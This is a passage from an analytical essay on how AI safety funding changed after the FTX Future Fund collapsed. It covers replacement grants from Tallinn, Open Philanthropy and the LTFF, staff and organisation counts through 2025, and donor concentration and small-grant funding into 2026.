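Jaan Tallinn increased his giving sharply in 2023. In the second half of that year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) expected its grant round to distribute $21.29 million, nearly all of it Tallinn's money. This was just above its planned range of $9 million to $21 million. The total included $9.62 million recommended by Lightspeed Grants, a newer programme that he also largely financed and that had planned to give away $5 million.

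Lightspeed was fairly close to the Future Fund's regrants in scale and style. It made about 95 awards in the round, many of them to individuals. The 42 awards under $50,000 totaled roughly $800,000. Seven awards, worth about $413,000, mention interpretability in their names, while none on the Future Fund's lists did. So Tallinn's money went partly to different projects from the ones FTX had dropped.

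The replacement money also came late for anyone who had been relying on an FTX payment in November 2022. A student with fees due in January 2023 could not wait for a grant round in the second half of that year, though an organisation with savings could.

### The Long-Term Future Fund runs short

For a student or independent researcher, the obvious alternative to the Future Fund was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). It recommended 327 grants worth about $13 million between January 2022 and April 2023, averaging around $40,000 each. Applications to the LTFF rose from about 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. The LTFF raised its funding bar at the end of 2022, and estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year.

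In the spring of 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was spending about $1 million a month. On 3 July it had $992,871 left, enough for about one more month. It paused roughly the weakest 40% of the applications that had met its funding bar, and tried to raise at least $10 million for the coming year. One person who applied in April said they had heard nothing after four months and two emails.

The LTFF granted $6.67 million in 2023, according to Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. If it gave about $3 million of that from March to May, it averaged only about $400,000 a month over the other nine months.

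The FTX collapse was probably only part of the reason. Applications had been rising since before it, and the LTFF was also trying to depend less on Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 45% of its money in 2022. To ease the change, Open Philanthropy offered $2 for every $1 from small donors, up to $3.5 million. The offer helped, but it also required the LTFF to spend part of 2023 fundraising.

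The regranting platform Manifund also started in 2023. Its founder, Austin Chen, came from Manifold Markets, one of the organisations the FTX estate later sued. Manifund can complete a grant within days and publishes its grants, so outsiders can follow the projects its regrantors choose. In 2025 it gave about $6 million through 234 grants, an average of roughly $26,000.

### How much other donors replaced

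No comparable totals exist for 2022 and 2023, but the available figures allow a rough estimate for the donors that mattered most to FTX's technical grantees.

| Donor | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund, AI safety | $32M | $0 | −$32M |
| Open Philanthropy, technical AI safety | $25M | $31M | +$6M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, AI safety | $6M | $30M | +$24M |
| LTFF, AI safety | $6.5M | $4.3M | −$2M |
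| Total | about $70M | about $65M | about −$4M |

The Open Philanthropy figures come from Cotra. By mid-October 2023 she had recommended about as much in grants as in all of 2022, and $31 million is the total she would have reached by December at that pace. The other figures come from McAleese's overview or build on it. The overview puts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's AI safety grants at $53 million since 2019, including $30 million in 2023, which leaves an average of less than $6 million a year for 2019 to 2022. The LTFF figure for 2022 assumes that two thirds of its money went to AI safety, which is McAleese's estimate for 2023.

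On these figures, the other three donors together gave about $28 million more in 2023 than in 2022, replacing nearly nine tenths of what the Future Fund had promised. But they did not also provide the field's usual growth. McAleese found that the AI safety grants he tracked had increased by an average of about $13 million a year. At that rate, the total in the table would have been about $83 million for 2023, around $17 million more than the four donors gave.

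This estimate could easily be wrong by $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was growing, so it probably gave more than $6 million in 2022, which would make its increase smaller. But FTX never paid some of the $32 million, so the real loss was also smaller. Some of Open Philanthropy's rescue grants may be in the 2022 column or under another heading.

The table leaves out some new funding sources that appeared in 2023. The British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April, and a group of AI companies promised $10 million for safety research in October. OpenAI offered another $10 million in December. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million over two years, $5 million of it from Open Philanthropy. With these included, funding for AI safety rose sharply in 2023. However, most of this new money came too late to help people who had lost Future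 Fund grants, or was meant for other kinds of recipients.

### Money, people and organisations since 2020

McAleese also counted people and organisations, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). The next table combines his counts with the available funding figures. The columns for new organisations come from the founding dates in his lists, with one duplicate removed.

| Year | AI safety grants, all available estimates | Open Philanthropy's technical grants | Full-time staff | New technical organisations | New non-technical organisations |
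|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $10M–$50M | – | – | 3 | 2 |
| 2021 | – | – | – | 9 | 2 |
| 2022 | about $70M, four donors | about $25M | 400 | 14 | 4 |
| 2023 | about $80M, three donors | about $31M | – | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | – | $40M | – | 15 | 11 |
| 2025 | about $540M, six donors | over $130M | 1,100 | 5 by September | 2 by September |

The figures in the first money column are rough, because the estimates cover different donors and define AI safety differently. The 2023 figure is higher than in the previous table because it uses McAleese's $46 million for all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants, including policy work. The 2020 range is the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of spending on reducing AI risk.

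Open Philanthropy's technical grants are a better guide to the trend, since they come from one programme. They grew by about a quarter in 2023 and by a little more than that in 2024, then more than tripled in 2025 (Open Philanthropy, 2025). The 2025 increase came more than two years after FTX failed, so it is weak evidence of how easily projects coped in 2023.

Missing data can reverse a trend in figures like these. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), which covers effective altruist grants for all causes, at first found a steady decline since 2022, but data added later changed some of its conclusions.

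The number of people working on AI safety grew from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or roughly 40% a year. Technical research staff doubled from 300 to 600, while staff in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work rose from 100 to 500. McAleese's earlier post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, came out in September 2022, while the Future Fund was still making grants. Its model predicted 484 technical staff in 2025. The later count was 620, so technical staffing exceeded a forecast that did not account for the loss of FTX funding.

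Some of that surplus may come from better counting, since the new list includes organisations the old one missed. One commenter thought the method left out many academics and Chinese institutes. Another, from a Cambridge research centre on the list, said perhaps only a quarter of the centre's 25 staff worked on the relevant questions. McAleese's yearly staff curve doesn't help find a dip either. His lists have only one staff figure for each organisation, and the curve apparently uses that recent figure for every year since the organisation was founded. Anthropic's safety team, for example, would count as 40 people in 2021, when the whole company was about that size or smaller.

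The founding dates show the only sign of a setback in the field-wide counts. The number of new technical organisations rose from 3 in 2020 to 9 in 2021 and 14 in 2022, then fell to 10 in 2023 and recovered to 15 in 2024. If it had kept rising by five or six a year, it would have reached about 20 in 2023. The drop came when one would expect it, in the year after the FTX collapse.

I wouldn't put much weight on the drop from 14 to 10, though. It could easily be chance, and some of the dates are doubtful. Palisade Research is listed under 2024, for example, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund was already supporting it in 2023. METR, one of the ten organisations in 2023, was a new name for an existing team. The lists also include only three closures among 70 technical entries, so small groups that started with FTX money and soon closed are probably missing. Leaving them out would understate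 both the number of groups started in 2022 and the fall in 2023.

### What the growth says about FTX

AI safety grew after losing one of its largest donors, and the simplest reading is that it didn't need that donor. This is true of the field as a whole by 2025, when it had nearly three times as many people as in 2022 and the Future Fund's $32 million would have been about 6% of what the main donors gave.

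But the field could be expected to grow after ChatGPT whether or not FTX's money had mattered. Of the roughly 700 additional staff McAleese found, about 135 worked for the British AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and their American counterpart. Governments created these bodies after ChatGPT and fund them from taxes, so they would probably exist even if FTX had never given anything to AI safety. Their growth is not evidence that a Berkeley non-profit could manage without its donor. Even excluding their staff, the field more than doubled.

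Replacement money also hid some of the loss. Tallinn had the money to give five times his usual amount in 2023, and he might have increased his giving that year even if FTX had survived, in which case the field would have had both his money and FTX's. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) chose among FTX's former grantees and its own with a budget that had just shrunk. It wrote in its review of 2023 that the collapse had "left a sizable funding gap" in AI risk and pandemic prevention. By then its assets had recovered half their losses and were at about three quarters of their earlier value.

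The second reading fits 2023 better. Other donors roughly replaced FTX's money that year, but existing projects faced a higher bar for funding, and fewer technical organisations may have started. By 2025 there was so much new money that the collapse probably had little remaining effect on the field's size. Neither reading supports the idea that FTX's money made no difference while it lasted.

A supporter of the first reading could fairly reply that the field didn't depend on FTX, because it had several willing donors and giving more in a crisis is part of how it works. But the other donors also need to have money at the time, and in late 2022 the largest of them had lost almost half its assets for unrelated reasons. If Tallinn's fortune had fallen as far, the 2023 table would look much worse.

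### Fewer independent donors

FTX supplied nearly half of the $70 million in the 2022 estimate. After FTX collapsed, the field relied more heavily on Open Philanthropy, which gave about 57% of the $80 million from the three main donors in 2023. The average grants below are calculated from more recent figures in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a mid-2026 survey of donors.

| Donor | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Average grant in 2025 |
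|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | $1.8M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | – |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | $390,000 |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | – |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | $370,000 |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M | $26,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | – |

Coefficient Giving supplied about 74% of the 2025 total, so the field depended more on one donor than it had in 2022. In *Open Phil’s GCR team is growing*, Rosenfeld and maura (2025) expected Coefficient Giving to give well over $500 million that year to AI and biosecurity together, more than 60% above 2024. If the 2026 forecasts are right, its share of AI safety money will fall to about 56%, mainly because Longview and the OpenAI Foundation plan to give much more. Some of these forecasts are crude. For example, the Longview figure is double the amount it moved in the first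 half of the year.

A dominant donor can also leave a gap by changing what it funds. By late 2024, Good Ventures had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on digital sentience, outreach to high school students and the rationality community. The Survival and Flourishing Fund helped some of the affected groups. In 2025 it recommended $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, one of the think tanks, and $1.3 million for Lightcone. That year it gave $34 million to 89 organisations, with 86% going to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

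The two donors have been less separate since 2026, when Moskovitz joined Tallinn in giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The grants it lists for that year total about $63 million, far more than the bulletin's forecast, and about $29 million came from Moskovitz. He gave $3 million to Lightcone and $785,000 to the Foundation for American Innovation, both of which Good Ventures had stopped funding. The people recommending these grants don't work for Coefficient Giving, so a project that Coefficient Giving turns down can still get Moskovitz's money. But if his fortune collapsed as Bankman-Fried's did, funding through both Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund would shrink at the same time.

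### Small grants recovered last

Established organisations such as CAIS and METR soon raised more than FTX had given them. New organisations did reasonably well too. Most of Cotra's grants up to October 2023 went to groups that hadn't existed before 2021 or to research that had only recently become possible. By 2024, people were founding technical organisations slightly faster than in 2022.

Small grants to individuals took much longer to recover. From January 2022 to April 2023, the LTFF recommended grants at a rate of nearly $10 million a year. According to the bulletin, the rate is now about $3 million a year, payments may be late, and the LTFF hasn't published a payout report for a long time. Adding Manifund's $6 million brings the total to about $9 million, slightly less than the LTFF alone was giving when FTX failed. Funding for the whole field grew severalfold over the same period.

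Other funders also support individuals. According to Berger, Open Philanthropy's open calls had led to hundreds of promising small grants by the end of 2022, and its successor still made 226 AI grants of all sizes in 2025. But a large donor that is short of staff has good reason to prefer large grants, because investigating a $30,000 grant can take nearly as long as investigating a $300,000 one. Karnofsky's new rules also counted the time a grant took against it.

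More small grants may become available. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, began making quick grants to individuals and new projects in 2026 and expects to give about $4 million. Lightcone Commons, which Habryka announced the same year, expects to give $20 million and plans four rounds a year with a shorter application process. Its first decisions were due in October 2026, almost four years after the Future Fund's staff resigned.
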